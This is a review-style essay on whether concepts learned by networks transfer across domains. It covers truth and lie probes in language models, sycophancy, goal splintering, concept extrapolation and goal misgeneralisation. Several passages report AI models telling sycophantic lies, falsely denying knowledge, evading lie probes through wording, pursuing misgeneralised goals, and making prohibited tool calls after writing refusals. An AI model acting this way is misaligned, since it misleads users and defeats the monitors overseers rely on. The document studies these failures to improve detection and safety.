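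The readout is easy to inspect, but the concepts can still fail to transfer. If patients with enlarged hearts mostly came from one hospital, the network might learn to predict an enlarged heart whenever that hospital's token appeared in an image. People also have to label every concept in every training image, which is impractical for large collections.

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, had a network learn its own concepts and tried to keep them consistent across domains. The network scores each picture on every concept, estimates how relevant each concept is, and combines the scores and relevance estimates into an answer. It must also reconstruct the picture from the concept scores, which discourages the loss of too much information.

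Two further training objectives encourage consistency. One trains the network to give similar concept scores to altered copies of the same picture, such as cropped and recoloured versions of a photo of a chair, and different scores to different pictures. The other averages the concept scores for each class over examples from both domains and trains the network to score every picture in the class close to that average. This averaging requires some labelled pictures from the new domain, so the method is a way to adapt with little data and does not test whether a concept transfers without any.

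The improvement in accuracy was mostly small. Sinha and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary one on pictures of office objects in four styles. Across the twelve ways of moving from one style to another, their network averaged 67.3 per cent accuracy and the ordinary one 66.2 per cent. The largest gains, of more than four percentage points, were in moving from art or real photographs to clip art. The ordinary network did slightly better in a few other pairs.

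The results for digits are more informative because they depend so much on direction. A network that moved from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits scored 92 per cent with ordinary training and 95 per cent with the new method. In the opposite direction, the scores were 16 and 23 per cent, when guessing would give about 10. Both directions involve the same ten concepts and the same two domains. House numbers vary in colour, lettering and background, while the handwritten digits are plain figures on a plain background, so the narrowness of the training data probably explains much more of this difference than the network's design does.

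Sinha and colleagues also measured consistency, by dividing the number of concepts that two pictures of the same class share by the number that appear in either. On the object collections, this score ranged from 0.21 to 0.31 for an earlier self-explaining network and from 0.47 to 0.71 for theirs. After training mainly on handwritten digits, their network scored 0.89 on house numbers but classified only about a fifth of them correctly, so consistent concepts are not necessarily correct. A network that found the same concepts in every picture, whatever the digit, would get a perfect score. Also measuring the overlap between pictures of different classes would show whether the concepts distinguish a 3 from an 8.

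## Concepts read from inside language models

Designers choose the concepts that a concept bottleneck model must use, but a language model learns its concepts during training, so researchers have to look for them in its activations, usually with a probe. If the activations distinguish true statements from false ones, a probe might detect a false statement in the model's output even when the text looks convincing. Such a detector would be most useful in situations its builders had not foreseen, which is why much recent work tests whether a probe trained in one domain still works in another.

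The probe and the model can fail separately. Like any other classifier, a probe can learn a shortcut from its own training data, and that shortcut may fail in a new domain even if the model still applies the concept correctly there.

### How a perfect probe can reverse

A language model passes text through a series of layers, and after each layer every token has a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. To train a probe for truth, a researcher gives the model statements labelled true or false and records the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the tokens. The simplest probe, a difference of means, subtracts the average activations for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The result, w, is a direction in activation space. To score a new statement with activations h, the researcher multiplies each number in h by the matching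 number in w and adds up the products. The probe rates statements with higher scores as more likely to be true. Logistic regression finds w by fitting predicted probabilities to the labels, but the scoring is the same.

To test transfer, she keeps w fixed and scores statements from another domain. Most studies report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one.

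Suppose that a model has only two activations. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 3 if the statement names a city and the country it is in, and −3 if it names the wrong country, whether or not the statement contains "not". For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", the difference of means is (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). This is the same direction as (1, 3), which gives these scores:

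| Statement | True? | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Paris is in Spain | no | (−1, −3) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | (1, −3) | −8 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 3) | 8 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones. Both activations predicted truth in the training data, but the second is larger, so it affects the probe's score more, and its link to truth reverses when a statement contains "not". The model's activations do contain the information needed to classify all four statements correctly, using the direction (1, 0). Training the probe on all four would produce this direction, because the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0).

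### The dispute over a truth direction

In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that classifiers Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had built to detect truth from activations failed on negated versions of the same statements. Later that year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent truth along a direction that carries over between topics and sentence structures. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed that the failures on negated statements occur because models have one direction for truth in general and another that reverses with negation, much like the example above.

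Whether a truth probe also works on negated statements depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" as true or false. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The middle-layer probes classified both kinds well.

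Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38 per cent and the general one for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. The early layers may therefore register something like whether the city and country match, before the model has taken account of "not". Researchers would reach opposite conclusions about the same model if some looked only at layer 7 and others only at the middle layers.

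Besides negation, changing the number of cities listed in a statement hurt transfer. In one task, the model read statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. Two cities can be checked as separate facts, while five require counting. But the statements also get longer as the counting gets harder, so Poulis and colleagues could not rule out statement length as a cause.

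When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each simple fact, the best probe direction became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. But probes trained on two-step arithmetic, which transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, scored 0.96 with it. A probe's domain therefore includes the layer and the prompt as well as the subject of the statements.

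### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of truth probes across domains. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The ethical statements describe acts that people generally consider right or wrong, such as telling a jury the correct information.

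They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again on behalf of an invented user who claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

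Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in the domain it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests in which models lie to achieve a goal. They failed on the two new sets of lies, scoring about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth.

The labels may explain some of this, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a true statement is a lie when somebody has asked for a false one. Even so, a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0 in that domain, and one that tracked honesty as Ying and colleagues define it should have scored close to 1, so a score of 0.55 fits neither. The sycophantic answers are also ambiguous, because an expert's opinion is evidence and may sometimes have changed what the model represented as true.

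When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well in each as the best probe trained on a single domain. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain often fails to find it. However, they trained the all-domain probe on examples from every domain in the test, so its success does not show that it would transfer to a new one.

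This direction also may not correspond to a single concept. Suppose a model represents truth in history with its first activation and truth in chemistry with its second. Each activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in its own subject, and 0 in the other subject. The direction (1, 1) then classifies statements in both subjects perfectly, although the model has two separate concepts. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

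After finding a direction that worked in all domains, the researchers looked for others by removing it from the activations, training a new probe on what remained, and repeating this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across domains. After removing these shared directions, the researchers could still find others that worked in one domain but were close to chance elsewhere. They therefore propose a spectrum, in which the same model contains general directions, narrow ones, and ones shared by a few domains.

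To test whether the model uses these directions, they steered a smaller Llama model by adding a direction to its activations while it answered factual questions. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The general direction, though useful for detecting falsehoods, narrowed the gap by 0.07, which multiplies those odds by about 0.93.

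Both effects are small. The test also favoured the domain-specific directions, because it used factual questions and most of those directions came from factual statements. The general direction was also fitted to the sycophantic lies, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm.

Ying and colleagues also found a difference between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and chat models, which are then trained to be helpful in conversation. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The two changes occur together, but showing that one causes the other would require reversing the change in the activations and testing whether the model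 becomes less sycophantic.

### When two probes agree

If two probes point in similar directions, one might expect each to work in the other's domain. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal directions and −1 for opposite ones. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, this predicted the AUROC in a new domain only moderately well, with an R² of 0.56. A different version, which takes account of how much the activations vary, had an R² of 0.98. For two probes a and b, it is

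cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. It gives more weight to activations that vary a lot there, because an activation that hardly changes cannot affect which statements score highest.

The probe trained on affirmative statements is (1, 3), and one trained on negated statements is (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. If the first and second activations are uncorrelated in a third domain and have variances of 100 and 1 respectively, the probes' weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, and they rank the statements in much the same order.

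This formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained in the test domain is already nearly perfect there, so any other probe whose scores agree with it must do well too. This makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising than it looks. A developer also cannot use the measure to predict transfer to a domain where she has no labels, because she would need them to train the second probe.

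### Missing information or the wrong direction

A probe could fail in a new domain because the model's activations do not distinguish correct from incorrect answers, or because they do so along a different direction. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example of the second case in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained probes on 11 models using TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers to new TruthfulQA questions with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

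On HaluEval, a collection in which each question comes with a passage and an answer, the same probes scored only 0.18 to 0.47. But new probes that Cho and colleagues trained on HaluEval, using the same kind of activations from the same models, reached 0.99, so the activations did contain information that separated right answers from wrong ones. Scores far below 0.5 are also evidence of this, since a probe that had found no such information would score about 0.5. Reversing the sign of the worst probe would raise its score from 0.18 to 0.82.

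The repair resembles retraining the last layer of an image classifier, except that the faulty readout was the researchers' own and not part of the model. It shows that a probe can separate the activations by HaluEval's labels, but not that the models recognise correct answers. For example, if HaluEval's wrong answers have a distinctive style, a probe could reach 0.99 by detecting that style. The ordinary cosine between the two probe directions was only 0.08 in absolute value, as expected if the probes detected different things, but Ying and colleagues' results suggest that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide.

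### Telling lies from their wording

Researchers have had particular trouble separating the concept of lying from the words that accompany it. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained each probe on a small model's lies about one topic (geography, science or history, with 12 facts per topic) and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six train-test pairs.

However, Nyoma always used the same role-play prompt to get the model to lie. That prompt begins by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A probe that recognised the game would have scored 1.000 without detecting deception. Nyoma points this out and recommends testing a probe on lies produced by a different kind of prompt. In another experiment, Nyoma changed both the prompt format and the model family, using a method for translating between models' activations, and the average score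 fell to 0.821. This suggests that the probe had learned something beyond a single template, although it still learned from lies that the researcher had requested.

Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four models with public weights, includes a harder case in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does know. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 0.12 on these lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but detected none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which allows false alarms on 1 per cent of answers to ordinary instructions.

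This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose honest answers score about 0 and lies about 10 in the home domain, so the developer sets the detector to flag scores above 5. If honest answers score about −10 in a new domain and lies about 0, the AUROC is still perfect, but the detector flags nothing. A good AUROC in a new domain therefore does not show that the detector is ready for use there.

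A detector can also score well on these lies by recognizing their wording. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every such denial scores 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." To find a direction that represents knowledge, they wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and added the same scripted denial after each. The difference between the mean activations for the two sets of questions separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. Other directions, found by having the models play honest and dishonest characters, mostly tracked the wording of the reply.

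### Language proficiency and moral framing

Probes for concepts unrelated to truth have the same difficulty. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict how well the writer of a text knew a foreign language, on the standard European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. The study covered seven models and about 6,000 texts from nine collections in seven languages. It measured agreement with the official levels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, with large errors counting more than small ones.

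On new texts from the same nine collections, the probes averaged 0.587. On texts from a collection left out of training, the average fell to 0.379. A simple program that used only text length and average sentence and word length scored about 0.45 and 0.34 on the two tests, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

The probes may have learned to recognise the collection, much as some X-ray classifiers recognised the hospital. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 were at level A2 or B1, so a probe that recognised Italian could predict the level fairly well. The levels may also have meant different things in different collections. Some came from trained raters and some from the course the student attended, and in one collection judges had compared the essays in pairs. If a B1 text in one collection would have been B2 in another, even a perfect measure of proficiency from the first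 would lose accuracy when applied to the other.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, studied whether models distinguish moral questions about rules from moral questions about outcomes. Most of the questions followed one of two templates, which began "Given the social rule that" or "Considering the outcomes and effects". A probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but so did a classifier that only counted words.

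Shi trained the probe on three of the four sources of questions and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each source in turn. Its accuracy on the omitted source was 1.00, 0.90, 1.00 and 0.517. In the source where it failed, both kinds of question began with "Given that", which removed the most obvious difference in wording. This suggests that the probe relied on wording in the other sources.

Shi also wrote 32 questions with new phrasings. The probe got 19 of them right (59.4 per cent), compared with 50.0 and 43.8 per cent for two word-counting classifiers and 75.0 per cent for a hand-written list of keywords. Random guessing would do at least as well as the probe about one time in five, so the result is very weak evidence that the model represents the two kinds of moral question separately from their wording.

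### Grammar and hierarchy

Grammaticality transfers much better. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained difference-of-means probes on 25 models using example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. They then tested the probes on 67 sets of sentences from another benchmark, each about one rule, such as subject-verb agreement. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five percentage points. The success rate rose from 13 per cent for the smallest model to 94 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

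In another experiment, Li and Kim trained each probe on a single set and tested it on others. Excluding tests in which both sets covered the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the average success rate by only about two percentage points. Accuracy was about seven points higher when both sets covered the same phenomenon, so the probes also learned something specific to the sentences they were trained on.

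Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable, so a probe might only have been detecting how likely the model found each sentence. Li and Kim tested this by reversing the usual link in the training data, pairing improbable grammatical sentences with probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes had relied on probability, their accuracy should have fallen sharply, but the largest average fall for any model was about three percentage points. Grammar probes also succeeded in about 56 per cent of tests on other grammar datasets, but in only about 11 per cent of tests on other qualities of a sentence, such as plausibility and truth. Li and Kim's criterion for success is lenient, but these controls make grammaticality the best-supported case of transfer among these concepts.

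Language models may represent grammar consistently because predicting almost every word depends on it. This would fit the Othello experiments, in which the network represented the board best where its training task required it. Predicting text doesn't depend as constantly on a single concept of truth, since a model also has to predict fiction, errors and lies.

The evidence on hierarchy is mixed. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had models find paths through small tree diagrams, in which each point branches into two others. They trained one probe to read the distance between two points and another to read a point's depth, meaning its distance from the top. They trained the probes on trees with one or two levels below the top and tested them on trees with three or four. The distance probe transferred well, but the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of only about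 0.2 to 0.3 with true depth.

Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can work out distance from how nearby points relate, whereas depth requires it to keep track of the top of the hierarchy. They also found weaker signs of hierarchy in the steps of mathematical reasoning. When they removed the activations that encoded distance between steps, a 14-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy on problems it had solved before fell by about 34 percentage points. Removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 6 points. In a reasoning model, the corresponding drops were 5.5 and 2.7 points.

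### Moving directions and steering with them

Cho and colleagues also steered Qwen2-7B-Instruct with the direction from their TruthfulQA probe. The model's error rate on other TruthfulQA questions was 56 per cent without steering. Steering towards "correct" lowered it to 52 per cent and steering the other way raised it to 61 per cent, while random directions changed it by less than one point. The direction therefore influences answers on TruthfulQA, but Cho and colleagues did not test it on other datasets, and their probes' weak results elsewhere give reason to doubt that it would work there.

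In Nyoma's experiments, the direction that detected lies did not work for steering. Adding it to the activations for eight honest answers produced incoherent text instead of lies, and subtracting it from the activations for eight lies never produced the truth.

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by reading concepts from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Correctness does not seem to match a single feature, since Cho and colleagues found that no feature from existing autoencoders explained as much as 6 per cent of the variance.

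Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, examined whether such features carry over from one model to another. They approximated a larger model's activations by multiplying those of a smaller model from the same family by a learned matrix and adding a learned constant. They used this mapping to move an autoencoder from a model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million. The transferred autoencoder reconstructed the larger model's activations less well than one trained on that model, but probes that used its features were almost as accurate once retrained. Even without retraining, the probes did much better than random on most of the eight datasets.

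Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors that make a model answer in another language. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, so a good average can hide complete failures here too.

Their experiments show that two models can represent a concept in similar ways but along different directions. They changed the model but not the kind of text, so they don't show that an autoencoder's features keep their meaning in a new domain. Without a learned mapping of this kind, Cho and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between models. A GPT-2 probe scored 0.59 on the next larger version, where a probe trained on that version scored 0.68, and probes moved between model families scored 0.44 to 0.48.

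### Training a probe on several domains

Many of these failures seem to have the same remedy. In the invented example about Paris, training on both affirmative and negated statements gave a direction that worked for both. Cho and colleagues tested whether this carries over to data that the probe has not seen. They trained probes on several question-answering datasets at once and tested them on one that they had left out:

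| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The gains are large for every model except GPT-2. The GPT-2 models are smaller and were not trained to follow instructions, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences matters.

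The method does not always work. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained on eight collections at a time, and their probes still fell almost to the level of the simple program. Shi's probe learned from three sources and performed at chance on the fourth. The published averages can also make the method look more dependable than it is. Cho and colleagues leave HaluEval out of their figures because they consider its format too different. Shi's average of 0.967 leaves out the source on which the probe failed, and including it lowers the average to 0.854. The omitted cases are the most important ones for someone who needs to know what happens in an unfamiliar domain.

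Training on more domains rules out more of the directions that work in only some of them, but it cannot rule out a direction that works in all of them and fails in the next. The theorems on domain adaptation describe the same limit. In the example about Paris, the first activation was 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with or without "not". Suppose that when a user has stated an opinion, this activation is instead 1 for statements that agree with the user and −1 for statements that disagree. The probe would then score sycophantic lies as true, and the developer could not have discovered this from the affirmative and negated statements.

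Training a probe on all but one domain and testing it on the one left out, for each domain in turn, gives a better estimate of how it will perform in a new domain than testing it on familiar ones, provided that the new domain resembles those already collected. The estimate is less reliable for a kind of lie that nobody thought to collect. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that are as diverse as possible, but warn that the probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

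A few labels from the new domain can help a lot. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues needed only 25 labelled examples to reach an AUROC of 0.69 with GPT-2, about 90 per cent of what they achieved with all the data. Labelling a few dozen essays or sentences takes little work, but a developer can't label examples of a new kind of lie until somebody has found some.

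## Goals and safeguards that depend on learned concepts

A lie detector can only be as reliable as the concept of lying it uses, so the probes that scored near chance on sycophantic lies would make poor safeguards. Goals also depend on learned concepts. If a developer rewards a system for making people happy, its behaviour in a new situation will depend on which features of the training examples it treats as signs of happiness.

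### Goals that outlast their concepts

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong named this problem "model splintering". In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes it as what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down.

One of his examples is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas in the same way for every gas. Suppose a factory wants a machine to put the same amount of gas in every cylinder. If the cylinders have the same size and temperature, the law implies that equal amounts give equal pressures, so the machine can aim for either. But real molecules take up space, and the more accurate van der Waals equation accounts for this with constants that differ between gases, so at high pressure, equal amounts of two gases can have different pressures. Equal amounts and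 equal pressures are now different goals, and the original instruction doesn't settle which one the machine should follow.

In Armstrong's formal account, a model of the world consists of a set of features F, a set of environments E in which the model applies, and a probability distribution Q that predicts some features from others. A refinement is a better model that still covers the old environments, often with extra features. Let R be a goal, written as a score on the old features, and let q translate a new description of a situation into the old one by dropping the extra features. Then a new goal R* is an acceptable translation of R if

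R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every description e* of an old situation. The goal splinters if several natural translations meet this condition but disagree about new situations.

For example, a robot might earn a point for each red cube it finds among red cubes and blue eggs. During training, all the cubes are smooth and dark, while the eggs are furry and glow. "One point for red" and "one point for cube-shaped" fit the training equally well but give a red egg different scores. Stranger formulas also fit, such as one of Armstrong's that gives 1 point for a cube, ½ for smooth and ½ for dark, and subtracts 1 for red. A red cube like those in training still gets 1 point and a blue egg 0, but a smooth, dark, blue cube would get 2.

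People can often see which translation of a goal is right. If a robot is meant to stack one toy brick on another but only turns the brick upside down, anyone watching can tell that it has failed, and more human feedback would correct the goal. Armstrong contrasts this with cases in which people do not know the answer either. He imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. The word has covered reputation, personal integrity, chastity, the right to precedence and vengeance, yet people in a culture built on honour probably thought of it as one thing. Homer never had to choose between these meanings for a modern city, so there may be no answer for the AI to discover, in which case somebody would have to choose one.

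This is the unsettled-concept explanation applied to goals. The explanation doesn't imply that every extension of a concept is arbitrary. Armstrong thinks "all men are created equal" extends fairly directly to votes for women, although its writers did not intend this. He also thinks that concepts in physics usually have one clear successor, with exceptions such as temperature, which now means both a physical quantity and how hot something feels.

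### New inputs and revised concepts

One reader of Armstrong's original account objected that it combined two different problems. The reader gave the example of a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs. The classifier is outside its training domain when it is shown a white cat, but it has not revised its model of the world. The reader wanted to distinguish this case from splintering that a learning system causes by changing its own features.

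Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since ideas for dealing with one problem might help with the other. The reader replied that it matters for prevention. A developer can protect a system from unfamiliar inputs by controlling its surroundings or having it detect when they change. Protecting it from its own revisions requires changing how it learns, for example by defining the goal only in terms of sensor readings that no revision can alter. The reader agreed that once the goal has failed, the same remedies, such as switching the system off, may work for both problems. Armstrong was more interested in remedies the system could apply itself. He later said on AXRP that the two problems lie on a continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change in the laws of physics.

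The reader seems right about prevention, but if a goal is tied to a sensor, a capable system could achieve it by tampering with the sensor. Experiments on Armstrong's proposed remedy have mostly given systems new inputs, so they are weaker evidence about systems that revise their own concepts.

### Training two classifiers and asking which was meant

Armstrong calls his remedy concept extrapolation. The system generates several possible meanings of a concept, then chooses between them or acts cautiously until someone else chooses. For a classifier, one can train two versions that fit the same labelled data using different cues, find new examples on which they disagree, and ask a person to label those examples.

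*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method of this kind called DivDis. In its example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. The network has one shared body and two readouts, or "heads", and both heads must label these photographs correctly. The developer also supplies unlabelled photographs from the new domain, and training pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on them. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree about everything while using the same cue.

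If half the new animals are on the wrong background, and one head uses shape while the other uses the background, the heads' answers are independent. DivDis then selects the photographs on which the heads disagree most, such as one of a cow in the desert, for a person to label. One label can be enough to choose between two heads. In tests where the misleading cue had matched every training label, DivDis did better with 4 labels from the new domain than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

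DivDis depends heavily on the unlabelled data, and works best when the two cues conflict in about half of the unlabelled examples. Another method, D-BAT, maximises disagreement and works best when the cues conflict in all of them. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data differed from each method's ideal.

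*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tried to relax this requirement. In its method, ACE, the developer specifies the minimum share of new examples on which the cues conflict. If that share is 10 per cent and there are 100 new photographs, ACE finds the five most likely to be labelled "cow" by the first head and "camel" by the second, and the five most likely to be labelled the other way round. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently about those ten and leaves out the other 90.

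Daniels and colleagues tested this on six collections of images and text, varying the true share of conflicts from 10 to 100 per cent. With the minimum set at 10 per cent, ACE beat the other methods when the true share was 10 per cent, but did worse as the share rose. With the minimum set at 50 per cent, it did best when the true share was at least half and, as expected, poorly when it was lower, because that setting forces the heads to disagree about half the photographs even if the cues conflict in only a tenth of them. The developer therefore still needs a rough idea of how often the cues conflict in the new domain, although Daniels and colleagues also propose a way to estimate this without labels. They used the correct test labels to match heads to concepts, so the scores do not measure how well a person would choose between the heads. Some of the researchers, including Armstrong, work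 at Aligned AI, and a patent on the method is pending.

Real data usually contain more than two cues. Armstrong describes pictures with one handwritten digit above another, in which a zero always appears with a zero and a one with a one. People see two cues, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also work as a cue. Which cues matter depends on which ones stop occurring together in the new data. If the new pictures pair zeros with ones, the choice is between the top and bottom digits, but if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the choice is between the left and right halves.

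With n yes-or-no cues, there are 2ⁿ − 2 combinations in which at least two disagree, so the number of possible conflicts grows from 2 with two cues to 6 with three and 1,022 with ten. Even so, Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from training more than two classifiers. They also found that using the second-best network design and pre-training instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 points, so the learner's inductive bias still matters a lot.

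A single question can also fail to separate all the cues. Suppose the training cows were always on grass and in sunshine, and that one head uses grass while the other uses a mixture of shape and sunshine. If a person labels a sunlit cow in the desert, that label will select the second head, which may then fail in cloudy weather.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The same ambiguity can affect agents that learn through reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts on the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

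Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new domain but acts as though it had a different goal from the intended one. Some researchers argue that this may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, since a skilled agent can do more damage in pursuit of the wrong goal.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level could find coins anywhere in a new level. But some tasks need much more varied training. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

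In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line and was then offered a red line and a yellow gem. The training had not shown whether shape or colour mattered, but the agent went to the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used an earlier version of ACE on the original game. Their agent first learned from levels with the coin on the right, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. ACE proposed two possible goals, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. One version of the agent tried to maximise the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at a picture representing each goal and chose the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps using its own estimate of the reward. The researchers compared these agents with an ordinary one and with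 a simple program that cycled randomly between moves to the right:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The program in the first row ignores the coin but gets it nearly as often as the ordinary agent, just by bumping into it. The ordinary agent's 59 per cent is therefore weak evidence that it had partly learned to get the coin. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

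The human choice therefore seems to have changed the agent's goal, but the title overstates the result by saying the problem is solved. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the ordinary agent, it also had extra practice on levels with moved coins, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to move around those levels. The method is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check.

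### From conversation to tool use

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in conversation. Many of these models now also work as agents that run commands, edit files and use websites. A model that learned to avoid causing harm should also behave well as an agent, but one that only learned to write refusals might not.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models' responses to the same prompts with and without access to tools. The models refused in text-only settings, but violations rose substantially when tools were available. Sometimes a model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway. The model evidently recognised that it should refuse the request, so this looks like a readout failure, in which the concept affects the text but not the action. The paper also suggests that tools increase the pressure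 to complete the task, which could produce the same behaviour.

Further training in conversation may not solve this. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which researchers gave a misaligned model standard human feedback training. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. The paper argues that this is a general weakness of current methods, but acknowledges that nobody knows how large the gap usually is. *ClawSafety* (2026) also proposes that safety in chat does not fully transfer to agents, but it cites some encouraging evidence that agents' safety training survives later training to make them more helpful.

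Safety training can transfer well between tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using the same 55 tasks in a file system, then tested them without further adjustment in eight other environments, including a database, a shopping site and a command line. Without a defence, attacks on the agents succeeded 41.0 to 63.4 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A defence called MAGE reduced this to between 15.9 and 33.6 per cent, and the paper's own method, ReDiR, reduced it further in nearly every case.

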